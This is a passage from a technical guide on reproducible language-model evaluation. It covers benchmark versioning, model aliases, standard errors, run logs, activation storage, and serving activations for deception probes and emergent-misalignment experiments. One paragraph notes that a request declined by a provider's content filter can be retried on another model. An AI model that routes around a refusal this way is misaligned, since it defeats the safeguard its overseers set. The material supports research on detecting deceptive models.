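| GPT-4o | 90.9 ± 6.1 | 92.0 ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0 ± 7.0 | 95.5 ± 4.4 |

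The researcher has the top-left and bottom-right scores, which differ by 4.6 points. The models differ by 3.5 points within version 4 and by 3.1 within version 3. If these numbers were exact, the longer time limit would account for about a quarter to a third of GPT-5's apparent gain.

They aren't exact, however, and all three differences are smaller than twice the smallest standard error in the table. The example uses the benchmark's small edition, which has 20 competitions, so the original 4.6-point gap is roughly one extra valid submission. Matching the versions removes one explanation for the gap, but the test is still too small to show which model is better.

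### Rerunning old models or freezing the test

The researcher can fill in the table either by rerunning the old model on the new version of the test (backfilling) or by keeping the old version and running new models on it (freezing).

Backfilling applies the latest fixes to every model's results, but the work grows with the number of models. According to the changelog in Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench*, N rose from 2 to 7 between 16 February and 21 April 2026. A laboratory that tracked eight models and backfilled after each of those five increases would have made 40 reruns in nine weeks. It could instead wait until it had a new model to compare and rerun the eight only once. Even then, the full benchmark's data, about 3.3 terabytes, take around two days to download and prepare.

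If the test is frozen, each new model needs only one run. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to freeze it. The researcher finds the change that introduced the unwanted version, installs the code from just before that change, and confirms the task's version number before starting.

A frozen test keeps its old faults. Before version 7, MLE-bench's default agent could loop until it ran out of messages if a content filter repeatedly blocked the model. A laboratory that froze version 6 would keep penalising models with strict filters. The services that a frozen test depends on can also change. Kaggle no longer lets anyone accept the rules of two of the original competitions, so versions that still include them probably can't run in full.

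Backfilling is impossible once a company has withdrawn the old model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) defines a shut-down model as one that is no longer accessible. In July 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice before shutting down a group of audio models, which is enough time to run them on the current version of a test. Some models were never available to outsiders. Biderman and colleagues recount that when Meta's researchers introduced Llama, they had to copy scores for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from those models' technical reports because they couldn't run either model.

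If the old model is no longer available, the only way to compare directly is to run the new model on a frozen copy of the old test, if it still runs. Otherwise, a researcher can compare a third model's scores on both versions to get a rough idea of how much the test changed. This is weak evidence because the same change can affect models differently. A longer time limit, for example, might help a slow, careful model a lot and a fast one hardly at all. When this is the only evidence available, it is best to leave the old score out of any ranking.

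Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy. Activation experiments have this advantage because they need the weights anyway. A model fine-tuned through a company's API, like the two GPT models in Costa and Vicente's emergent-misalignment experiment, can become unavailable along with the service.

### Versions in lm-evaluation-harness and HELM

In lm-evaluation-harness, each task's settings file can contain a version number. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* tells developers to increase it after any breaking change to the settings and to describe the change in the task's documentation. The number doesn't show whether a change affects scores or only commands. Researchers usually report it with the version of the whole library, which Biderman and colleagues describe as a de facto reporting standard.

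Choosing a different prompt format on the command line, as in `arc_easy@cloze`, doesn't change the task's version number, so the format has to appear next to the score. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* promises that task files from lm-evaluation-harness 0.4 will keep working in 0.5, but that doesn't guarantee identical scores. It's worth running one old model under both versions when upgrading.

A new task also needs a default prompt, and researchers often disagree about it. Biderman and colleagues settle this in a fixed order:

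1. Use the procedure that people who train models agree on, if there is one.
2. Otherwise, use a clear official implementation.
3. Otherwise, use the procedure that people who evaluate models agree on.
4. Otherwise, choose among the common implementations, preferring those in papers that introduce new models.

Biderman and colleagues put model developers first partly for practical reasons. Developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and when they keep a model private, everyone else has to copy their method to get a comparable score. They also tend to learn early how best to test new kinds of model. But developers want their models to look good, and Biderman and colleagues themselves describe evaluations as advertisements. Following this order makes new scores comparable with published ones without showing that the published method was good.

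Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which develops HELM, gives each whole set of results a version number separate from the code's. In Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, the first results for HELM's image-and-text benchmark are version 1.0.0, although the code was at about version 0.5. HELM's results release v1.0.0, from the winter of 2023–24, still has its own folder on Stanford CRFM's server, next to v1.1.0 from February 2024. Each folder contains the run specifications for its scores.

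This makes it easy to compare models within one release. To compare across releases, a reader has to check the run specifications to see whether a test changed, whereas Inspect Evals shows this with one number. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM is in maintenance mode and Stanford CRFM plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards. Anyone who wants to compare a new model with HELM's published scores therefore has to freeze HELM's code and settings and run the model themselves.

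### A new model behind an old name

The task version is useless if the model has changed without anyone noticing. DeepSeek's retirement of `deepseek-v4-flash`, after which requests for that name went to a newer model, was one of several such changes. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records these among others:

| Date | Name in the request | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 | `deepseek-chat` | New version of V3; score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 39.6 to 59.4 |
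| 31 July 2026 | `deepseek-v4-flash` | Same architecture and size, with the later stages of training redone |
| 13 August 2026 | `deepseek-v4-pro` | Final release replaced the preview |
| 10 September 2026 | `deepseek-v4-flash` | Requests went to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture |
| 17 October 2026 | `deepseek-flash` | Updated V4.1 Flash; score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 36.8 to 42.6 |

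A researcher who ran the same command with `deepseek-v4-flash` in June, August and late September would have tested three different models. The older name `deepseek-chat` referred to seven models in turn between December 2024 and April 2026. Identifying the model behind one of these names therefore requires the date of the run. Inspect's documentation states that logs from after 10 September reflect V4.1 Flash, whatever name they contain.

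DeepSeek's own figures show how a change in the test can be mistaken for a change in the model. Between September and October, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that use a command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek named the agent software only in the October entry, so some of the gain could come from a change of software.

Google Cloud's *Open models* describes a safer policy for experiments, in which requests that use a retired model's name fail. This interrupts a run, but the researcher learns immediately that the model is no longer available.

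Even a single run can mix models. Anthropic's filters sometimes decline a request to a Claude 5 model, and a researcher can set Inspect to retry it on another Claude model. This helps finish the run, but the final score could then combine one model's answers to ordinary questions with another's answers to dangerous ones.

Graders need versions for the same reason. Replacing GPT-4o as the grader in the emergent-misalignment experiment could shift every arm's scores. In Inspect Evals, changing the default grader would presumably raise N because it changes the scoring, but assigning a different grader on the command line leaves N unchanged.

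With local models, researchers can fix the weights exactly. In lm-evaluation-harness, the `revision` setting can select a particular saved checkpoint, such as `step100000`. Even with the same weights, results can depend on the software that runs the model. According to *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's library, so the project treats Hugging Face as the reference and supplies a script for comparing the two. If the experiment includes training the model, researchers also need to version the training data and recipe.

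### What a standard error covers

lm-evaluation-harness reports a standard error with each score by default. It estimates how much the score would vary if the benchmark had contained other questions of the same kind. The harness calculates it with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new set of questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, computes the score on that set, and does this many times. The spread of the resulting scores is the standard error.

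The standard error of a percentage of correct answers is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of questions. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. The range within two standard errors of the score is about 74% to 86%, so a two-point improvement on HumanEval is weak evidence by itself that a model is better.

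Inspect Evals recommends treating differences within about two standard errors as noise. When two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). In the MLE-bench example, the version 4 scores have standard errors of 6.0 and 4.4, so the standard error of their difference is 7.4, and a difference of less than about 15 points would count as noise.

A researcher can often estimate the difference between two models more precisely by comparing them question by question. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 77%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be noise. But suppose the saved answers show that only A was right on 60 questions, only B was right on 30, and the two were both right or both wrong on the other 910. The standard error of the difference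 is then only 0.9 points, so A's lead is more than three standard errors. This calculation requires the result for every question, not just the two totals.

The standard error doesn't include the effect of the prompt. Biderman and colleagues give Mixtral's 56.7% on ARC-Challenge a margin of ±2.84 points, but changing the prompt format changed the score by 24.6 points. To measure that variation, a researcher has to run several formats and report the range. lm-evaluation-harness supports this through PromptSource, a library of alternative prompts for the same task.

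Variation between repeated runs is separate from variation between questions. A model that always picks the most probable token should get the same score every time, but its standard error isn't zero, because different questions could have given a different score. When a model samples its answers at random, that randomness adds to the standard error, but the researcher can't tell how much without repeating the run. Biderman and colleagues reproduce a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA in which ten runs with confidence intervals suggest very different conclusions from a single run.

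Repeating questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from asking only a few. Costa and Vicente asked every model eight questions, 30 times each, for 240 answers per model. If the questions' average alignment scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error when estimating the mean score on new questions of that kind is at least about 16/√8 = 5.7 points, however often the researcher repeats the eight. Treating the 240 answers as independent would give a much smaller standard error.

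A standard error computed from a single trained model doesn't include the variation between training runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, for example, some models showed emergent misalignment with only one of the two random seeds. A deception probe's accuracy also depends on choices such as which layer and token it reads, and resampling the test transcripts doesn't vary those choices.

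## What should a run record, and what happens when the record includes activations?

A researcher can compare two models question by question, or check which grader marked an old answer, only if the run saved more than its final score. All three frameworks can save the settings, prompts, responses and the score of each answer. Researchers can usually keep all the text because it takes up little space. Activations take up tens of thousands of times more space than the text they come from, so researchers who use them have to choose what to keep.

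### What each framework writes to disk

HELM creates a folder for each run and names it after the run entry. CRFM's *Tutorial* lists five files in it, all in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `run_spec.json` | The chosen scenario, adapter and metrics |
| `scenario.json` | The scenario and the questions it supplied |
| `scenario_state.json` | Every request to the model and every response |
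| `per_instance_stats.json` | The statistics for each question |
| `stats.json` | The statistics over all questions |

lm-evaluation-harness writes a results file, and its `--log_samples` option adds a file for each task with the individual inputs and outputs. The results file also describes the conditions of the run. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points*, it includes the model's arguments, the batch size (how many texts the model processes at once), the device, four random seeds, the commit that identifies the version of the code, and details of the software environment and tokenizer.

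Inspect writes one log file per task. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents the file's fields, which include the task version, the package versions, the model's arguments and the model in each role. For each sample, the log records the conversation, the output, the scores, any errors, and a list of events such as model calls and tool calls. It also records the commit of the researcher's code and whether there were uncommitted changes, but not the changes themselves, so it is worth committing the code before an important run.

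Inspect's default log format, `.eval`, is typically an eighth the size of the JSON version, and software can read one sample from it without loading the rest. Agent transcripts used to be much larger than necessary because every model call repeats the whole conversation. If a conversation grows by one message per call, 100 calls contain 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, only 100 of them different. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses logs better, which together reduced typical agent logs to about a tenth of their previous size.

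Inspect saves the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless the researcher asks for all of them. The first few are usually enough to check whether a temperature setting reached the API.

A log can still be wrong. UK AISI's *Changelog* shows that before version 0.3.284 of Inspect, released on 25 October 2026, an agent that edited an earlier message could also change the logged copy of what the model had received. Logging models that a researcher has already loaded and altered in Python is a more lasting problem. lm-evaluation-harness accepts such a model but can only log its source as "CUSTOM". Inspect also accepts models already loaded with the TransformerLens library, and UK AISI notes that the user can give such a model any name. A researcher whose own code adds a steering vector has to record the vector and its location separately.

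### A shared format for results

The three frameworks' records are incompatible, so comparing results across them requires conversion. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and converters for all three. One JSON file contains the settings and total scores, and an optional second file contains the individual prompts, answers and scores. The first file also lists the second file's location, row count and checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do.

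The project began in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. By May, contributors had added more than 200,000 results. The Coalition is a group from many institutions that wants to improve how people report evaluation results.

Batzner and colleagues used the format to check whether they could reproduce HELM's published results. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores answer by answer. On one benchmark, the published and new runs used the same HELM recipe but had no questions in common, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the published answers from Pythia, an EleutherAI model, were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores, a difference that would be easy to miss when comparing only the totals.

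The format also specifies what each metric means. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculate a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when they divide the total error by the number of tokens, and 8.79 when they divide the same total by the number of words.

But a converter can't recover settings that nobody recorded, and about 98% of the results in the collection don't identify the platform that ran the model. The format also works best for text. It has no top-level field for activations, and contributors can't add one without changing the format. However, the link to a second file would suit activations well.

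### Scoring old outputs again

Saved outputs let a researcher change the scorer without running the model again. In Inspect, `inspect score` applies a new scorer to an old log. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, the command adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, and the researcher can also postpone all scoring until after the run.

Suppose Costa and Vicente wanted to know how much their emergent-misalignment results depended on using GPT-4o as the grader. If all their models' answers were in Inspect logs, a second grader could score the same answers in 2,880 grading calls. They would not need to train or run any of the 12 models again, and any difference between the two sets of scores would come from the grading.

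lm-evaluation-harness offers less help. Its `--predict_only` option saves the outputs without scoring them, but lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* lists no command for scoring them later. The researcher can write a script that reads the saved samples, or rerun the task with saved responses.

People sometimes correct individual scores by hand, for instance after finding a bug in a grader. Inspect can record who made each correction and why, and it keeps the original score.

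A researcher can only rescore what the run saved. They can apply a new grader to saved text, but fitting a new deception probe requires activations. If the run didn't save them, the researcher has to run the model again.

### Resuming and caching

When a run fails partway, Inspect can retry it and reuse the samples that finished. It matches old samples to new ones by their IDs, so if the task shuffles the dataset, each sample needs an explicit ID. A retry also runs code named in the log, so UK AISI advises retrying only logs from people you trust.

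A cache saves responses so that a later run can reuse them. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect reuses a response only if the model's name and address, the conversation, the generation settings, the tools, and the epoch (the repetition number) all match. If the epoch didn't have to match, an experiment that samples 30 answers to a question could get 30 copies of the first one. Saved responses expire after a week by default.

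The list doesn't include model arguments, which could ruin a fine-tuning experiment. Inspect can run local weights under the name `hf/local`, with their folder as a model argument. If the cache works as documented, the control and treated arms would count as the same model. The treated arm would then receive the control arm's saved answers, and the experimenter would find no emergent misalignment. Retraining an adapter and saving it under its old name could cause the same mistake. Inspect's cache is off by default, and a researcher who turns it on can add a label, such as the name of the arm, to the matching rule.

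lm-evaluation-harness has one cache for the prompts it builds and another for the model's responses. The user chooses where to save the responses, and it is safest to use a different location for every checkpoint.

### How large activations are

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, one layer's vector takes up 8,192 bytes, and the vectors from all 32 layers take up 262,144 bytes. A token is about four characters of English text, or four bytes, so the activations take up about 65,000 times as much space as the text.

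For 1,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, the totals are:

| What the experimenter saves | Size |
|---|---|
| The text | About 4 MB |
| One layer, last token only | 8.2 MB |
| All layers, last token only | 262 MB |
| One layer, every token | 8.2 GB |
| All layers, every token | 262 GB |
| All layers, every token, written out as text | About 1.3 TB |

Real datasets can be much larger. If the 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled averaged 1,000 tokens, the full activations of this model would take up about 43 TB. One vector per transcript would need only 1.3 GB.

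The last row of the table matters because Inspect's Hugging Face provider can write activations straight into the log. With the setting `hidden_states=true`, it converts them to nested lists of numbers, ordered by generation step and then by layer. The activations for the 1,000 transcripts contain 131 billion numbers, which take up 1.3 TB at ten characters each, including the comma and space. Ten characters may be too few, since the 16-bit number closest to 0.1 is 0.0999755859375, which needs 15 characters before the comma and space.

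The `.eval` format compresses ordinary logs to an eighth of their size because they repeat the same words. It probably won't compress this text as much, because the later digits of activations look almost random. An eighth of 1.3 TB is 164 GB, which is less space than the original binary numbers take up.

Opening such a log is also difficult. A single transcript contains 1.3 GB of text, and its numbers take about 4 GB of memory once Python loads them into lists. Agent transcripts are worse, because each model call can save activations for the whole conversation again, and storing repeated messages only once doesn't remove these copies. The setting is convenient for checking a few short prompts on a small model, but researchers need another method for a full experiment.

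### Saving fewer activations

The simplest solution is to save only what the experiment will use. A linear deception probe that reads one layer at the last token needs 8.2 MB for the 1,000 transcripts, which is small enough to keep indefinitely.

On a new model, though, the experimenter doesn't know which layer works best. Saving every layer at the last token takes 262 MB and lets the experimenter try all 32. If the best token is also unknown, the experimenter can save every layer at every token for 50 transcripts, which takes about 13 GB. The experimenter can use those to choose a layer and token, and save only that vector for the rest. The 50 transcripts must stay out of the final test, or the probe will look better than it is.

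Storing only one vector per transcript limits later experiments. It rules out fitting a probe like Hollinsworth and colleagues' more powerful one, which read many layers and tokens. Keeping only the probe's output, one number per token, takes about 4 MB and limits later experiments further. That is enough to plot where in a transcript the probe detects a lie, but not to fit another probe.

### Compressing them

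Lossless compression can't shrink the activations much because their values look random. Rounding each number to 8 bits halves the 262 GB to 131 GB. Another method keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. Reducing each vector from 4,096 numbers to 256 would shrink the original 262 GB to about 16 GB.

The second method is risky for alignment experiments because the direction that separates lies from honest statements may account for very little of the variation, so compression could discard the information the probe needs. Before deleting the originals, the experimenter should fit the probe to the original and compressed versions of a small sample and check that its accuracy is the same.

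Even converting between two 16-bit formats can lose information. Many models run in bfloat16, which can represent very large numbers. Float16 is more precise, but its largest finite value is 65,504, so larger activations become infinite. One Inspect provider that returns activations, nnterp, loads models in float16 by default.

### Storing activations outside the log

The experimenter can instead save activations in separate binary files and log only a reference to them. This avoids the fivefold increase in size from storing them as text and keeps the log quick to open. The reference should include the layer, the token positions, the number format and the checkpoint, because the numbers can't be interpreted without them.

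A good reference is a content hash, a checksum long enough (64 characters for the common SHA-256 method) that two different files will practically never share one. If the experimenter names the file by its hash, anyone can recompute the hash later to confirm that the file is unchanged. Identical files also get the same name, so the store keeps only one copy.

Using hashes to avoid storing the same data twice only works when the copies are identical to the last bit. Inspect can save the state of a long-running sample with restic, a backup program that stores repeated data once. In October 2026, Inspect's developers had to fix the order in which it wrote one of the files so that restic could recognise the repetition. Activations have the same problem, since two runs on the same text may produce slightly different numbers and therefore different hashes.

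A hash of the settings serves a different purpose, which is to help a researcher find earlier runs with the same settings. Aleph Alpha Research's *Understanding Evaluation Results Guide* describes a framework that puts a short hash of the settings in the name of each results folder. This hash can't show that the results are the same, because somebody could retrain a checkpoint and save it in the same place, which would change the activations but not the settings. An experiment should therefore record both hashes.

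The main disadvantage of separate files is that people can lose them. Someone may send a colleague the log without the activations, or delete a large folder without realising that old logs refer to it. Inspect already stores some results separately. Its scanners, which search transcripts for particular behaviour, write their findings to a folder next to the log. UK AISI points out that researchers can then review findings from many evaluations together.

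### Recomputing them

The experimenter can also delete the activations and recompute them when needed. This requires the exact token IDs, the weights with any adapter or steering vector, the number format, and the software versions. The token IDs for the 1,000 transcripts take up about 4 MB. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB, but every experiment on that model can share one copy.

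Recomputing activations can be faster than reading them from disk. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 quadrillion operations to process a million tokens. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would finish in 80 seconds, while reading 262 GB of saved activations from a disk at 2 GB a second would take 131 seconds. Recomputing is also much faster than generating the transcripts, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

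For a model of this size, it makes sense to save the few vectors that the probe uses and recompute anything else. Recomputing is less attractive for a model that needs many GPUs, since a researcher may have to wait for them and spend a long time loading the weights. It becomes impossible if someone deletes the checkpoint, which is a real risk in experiments that train many versions of a model.

### Why recomputed activations differ slightly

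Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, the next number after 2,048 that float16 can represent is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the computer rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has the same result. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. GPUs usually add with more precision than this, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

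Each activation depends on sums of thousands of numbers. A GPU program called a kernel splits each sum into parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results. Different GPUs and software versions use different kernels, and the software may also switch kernels when the batch size changes. Small differences in one layer's results then pass into the next layer.

Repeating a run with the same settings may not reproduce the same batches, because batching can depend partly on timing. By default, Inspect's Hugging Face provider processes up to 32 requests together, but it runs a smaller batch if no new request arrives for two seconds. The results from lm-evaluation-harness include batch sizes, which can help explain a small difference between runs.

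These differences rarely matter to a probe. If rounding changes *w* · *h* + *b* from 2.00 to 2.01, the estimated probability of a lie rises from 0.881 to 0.882. The differences can matter much more when the model generates text. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can make the model choose the other one, and all the text that follows may differ. The experimenter should therefore recompute activations from the saved tokens, never from a newly generated answer.

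An experimenter can check recomputed activations by keeping the originals for ten transcripts at the probe's layer, which take up 82 MB, and comparing the vectors and probe outputs. This is better than comparing content hashes, which can't show whether the activations are close enough because changing one bit changes the whole hash. If the difference is much larger than the usual variation between runs, rounding probably isn't the cause, and the experimenter should check for a different chat template, the wrong checkpoint, or a probe that is reading the wrong token.

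## How can a model backend give experiments access to activations?

The deception probe needs a vector from the residual stream, but the standard requests in all three frameworks return only text or probabilities. Returning activations as well is difficult because each model family arranges and names its parts differently, and the fastest inference programs discard most intermediate values right after using them.

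### The same part under different names

Researchers usually load open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has separate code for each architecture. For example, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). Code that uses the wrong name stops with an error, so the researcher notices the mistake and fixes it.

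A change in what a layer returns is harder to notice. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned a tuple (a short list) whose first item was the activations. Since then they have returned the activations directly, which Dumas says caused silent bugs in many experiments. Suppose a researcher steers a batch of 32 prompts by adding a vector to `output[0]`. This steers all 32 prompts in the old version but only the first in the new one, because `output[0]` now holds only the first prompt's activations. The code still finishes, and the steering vector appears to have almost no effect.

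### Why fast engines hide activations

vLLM belongs to a class of programs called inference engines. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, describe three of the techniques that make these engines fast, and each one gets in the way of an activation experiment:

- **CUDA graphs.** The engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without involving the main processor. The usual way to read activations is a hook, a Python function that runs when the model reaches a certain part. Hooks run on the main processor, so a replay skips them.
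- **Continuous batching.** The engine combines tokens from many requests into one large table and changes the mixture at every step. The rows that belong to a given prompt keep moving.
- **FlashAttention.** Attention scores measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. FlashAttention computes them in small blocks and never writes them to the GPU's main memory.

An engine can run ordinary hooks in eager mode, where it launches each operation separately instead of using CUDA graphs, but this is slow. Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the time per token with that of unmodified vLLM. It rose by 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two popular research libraries, but by only 1.2% with their own system, OrigaMI, which builds the steering into the recorded CUDA graph.

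Reading an activation can also change the model's output slightly. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen3 model in vLLM. Reading the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit. Reading the queries and keys, which attention uses to compute its scores, changed the 16-bit output a little because the hook split up operations that the engine normally merges, which added rounding. Reading the attention scores themselves required changing the attention code. A probe on the residual stream is therefore one of the easier activation experiments to support.

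### One set of names for many models

One solution to the naming problem is to give every model the same hook points. TransformerLens does this by reimplementing each architecture in its own code. The attention pattern in layer 5, counting from zero, is always `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`. Other software can adopt these names, as *candle-mi 0.1.3*, a Rust library, has done. However, somebody has to reimplement each architecture, and the new version's numbers may differ slightly from the original model's.

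Dumas's library, nnterp, keeps the Hugging Face implementation and renames its parts. `model.layers_output[5]` returns a layer's activations in more than 50 model variants, whether or not the layer itself returns a tuple. When nnterp loads a model, it also checks that the activations have the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, and that changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught the Transformers 4.54 problem on the day it appeared.

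interp-engine, which runs the model-exploration tools on the website Neuronpedia, has the most extensive set of hook point names. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points for architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including points for models with several residual streams, where "the residual stream at layer 20" doesn't identify a single vector.

Most experiments need far fewer named locations. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods for reading or changing activations and found that eight locations within a layer were enough for all of them. Seven of the ten methods they chose as representative use the point just after the MLP, the second main part of a layer.

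Tools that use the same names may still number layers differently. Hugging Face's list of hidden states (another name for these activations) starts with the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so entry 21 is the output of the layer that nnterp numbers 20. vLLM's extraction feature uses the same numbering as Hugging Face, but leaves out a final normalisation that Hugging Face usually applies to the last entry. A probe fitted with one tool and run with another could therefore be given activations from the neighbouring layer. Neighbouring layers are often similar, so the probe might still work, but slightly worse.

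### Sending the experiment to the model

nnsight lets the experimenter send code that runs inside the model instead of choosing from a list of hook points. In one example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), three lines of Python set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to the value 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

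In the design they describe, nnsight turns those lines into an intervention graph. Some of the graph's connections carry values from the model to the experimenter's operations, and others carry results back into the model. The graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use layer 20's output to change layer 10 during the same pass. Researchers can save the graph as a JSON file and keep it under version control, so a run specification could include an exact description of the intervention.

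Researchers can also send an nnsight experiment to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, keeps large open models loaded and runs many people's experiments on shared copies. Adding `remote=True` to the nnsight code sends the experiment to NDIF. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama-3.1-405B, and NDIF offers to load others on demand, including checkpoints. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, researchers can use the service for free.

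Remote execution suits probes because the probe can run where the model runs. For 1,000 transcripts, the experimenter would receive 1,000 scores instead of several gigabytes of activations.

A service like this also lets more researchers study large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open models were available. They suggest that the engineering work needed to study large models is part of the reason.

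nnsight leaves each model's own names in place, however. The examples in *nnsight*, the package's current page, use `model.transformer.h` for GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` for Llama. An experiment written for one of these models needs editing before it runs on the other. nnterp is built on top of nnsight, so a researcher can use the common names for ordinary work and nnsight's own commands for anything unusual.

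### What Inspect's own providers return

With `hidden_states=true`, Inspect's Hugging Face and nnterp providers both return activations in the metadata of the `ModelOutput`. A scorer can then read them like any other part of the output.

The setting is applied to the model rather than to individual requests, so it affects every call. A task can't turn on activations from layer 21 for one sample and turn them off for the next. The setting also only reads activations. nnterp can steer a model, but the UK AI Security Institute's documented options for the provider don't include steering.

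The TransformerLens provider is more flexible but fits the harness less well. The researcher loads a model in Python, attaches any hooks, and passes the model to Inspect as an argument called `tl_model`. The hooks can do anything that TransformerLens allows. But a command line can only pass text, so the researcher can't choose this model with `--model` and has to start the run from a Python script. Systems that start runs from configuration files, such as METR's Hawk, have the same problem. The provider also doesn't support tools, which rules out most agent tests.

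The log of such a run can't include a description of the hooks, so a better interface would accept a written description and let the backend create the hooks from it.

### Extraction built into vLLM

vLLM has had its own way to save hidden states since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the developers wanted the feature for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models use the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a route for delivering them. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that stores the hidden states it receives, and another component writes them to disk.

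Activations are large, so the response contains only the path to a file that holds the hidden states and token IDs. The IDs show which token each vector belongs to.

The first version saved activations only for the prompt's tokens. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now describes an option to include the model's answer, which a lie detector usually needs. The researcher still has to choose the layers when the server starts, and the feature can't change activations. It also covers only a small part of the model. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* counts 37 tensors (arrays of numbers) per request on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 438 captures per pass for the project's own tool, which Yu and colleagues built.

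### How vLLM-Lens works

vLLM-Lens connects a fast engine to Inspect. It is a plugin for vLLM, and Cooney, in *vLLM-lens*, publishes it from the UK government's GitHub account. Installing it also adds a provider to Inspect. The researcher writes `vllm-lens/` before the model's name instead of `vllm/`, and existing text tasks should run as before.

A task can request activations alongside its other generation settings. Inspect has a field called `extra_body` for options that only some providers support, and vLLM-Lens reads `output_residual_stream` and a list of layers from it. Another option, `apply_steering_vectors`, contains the vectors to add, the layers and token positions at which to add them, and their strength. Because these options apply to a single request, a task can run an ordinary conversation, read activations from layer 21 on the next call and steer the model on the one after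 that.

The plugin then has to find each request inside the shared batch. Suppose vLLM processes three requests together, with five tokens from A, three from B and one from C. The engine puts the tokens in a table of nine rows and records that the requests start at rows 0, 5 and 8. If only B uses steering, vLLM-Lens adds the vector to rows 5, 6 and 7. The table's layout changes at the next step, so the plugin reads the starting rows again. Without this lookup, one experiment's steering vector could change another experiment's answers.

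When several GPUs share the work on each layer, they all end up with the same residual stream. vLLM-Lens therefore captures it on one of them but applies steering on all of them. It moves the captured activations to ordinary memory and compresses them without loss. vLLM sometimes runs a few tokens past the end of an answer, so the plugin also removes the surplus. The activations are then available in the metadata of Inspect's `ModelOutput`.

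A request can also name a LoRA adapter. One of Cooney's examples uses this to run an activation oracle, a model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. The request loads the oracle's adapter, inserts the activations at a chosen token position, and limits the answer to 50 tokens.

### A deception probe as a scorer

vLLM-Lens's developers include a deception probe for Inspect that takes only about a dozen lines. It is a scorer, so it runs after the model has finished the task:

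1. It sends the whole conversation back to the model and asks for one new token, together with the residual stream at layer 21.
2. It takes the activations from the output's metadata.
3. It applies the probe, which gives one score per token.
4. It returns the average as the sample's score.

The rest of the task doesn't have to change. The same scorer could run after a trivia question or a long agent task, alongside an ordinary scorer that checks the text.

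The example needs some changes before researchers can use it in a real experiment. It averages over every token, including those in the prompt, and the developers note that people normally use only some of the tokens the model generated. Suppose a 1,000-token conversation contains a 20-token lie, and the probe gives 0.9 on the lie and 0.1 everywhere else. The average is (20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.116. An honest conversation would get 0.100, so the averages would barely differ even though the probe scores the lie much higher than the other tokens.

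Sending the conversation back as text also means splitting it into tokens again, so the probe may run on different tokens from those the model wrote. The scorer doesn't use the sample's correct label. It outputs a score for how deceptive each conversation seems, and the researcher has to add a metric, such as AUC, that compares those scores with the labels.

### How fast it is

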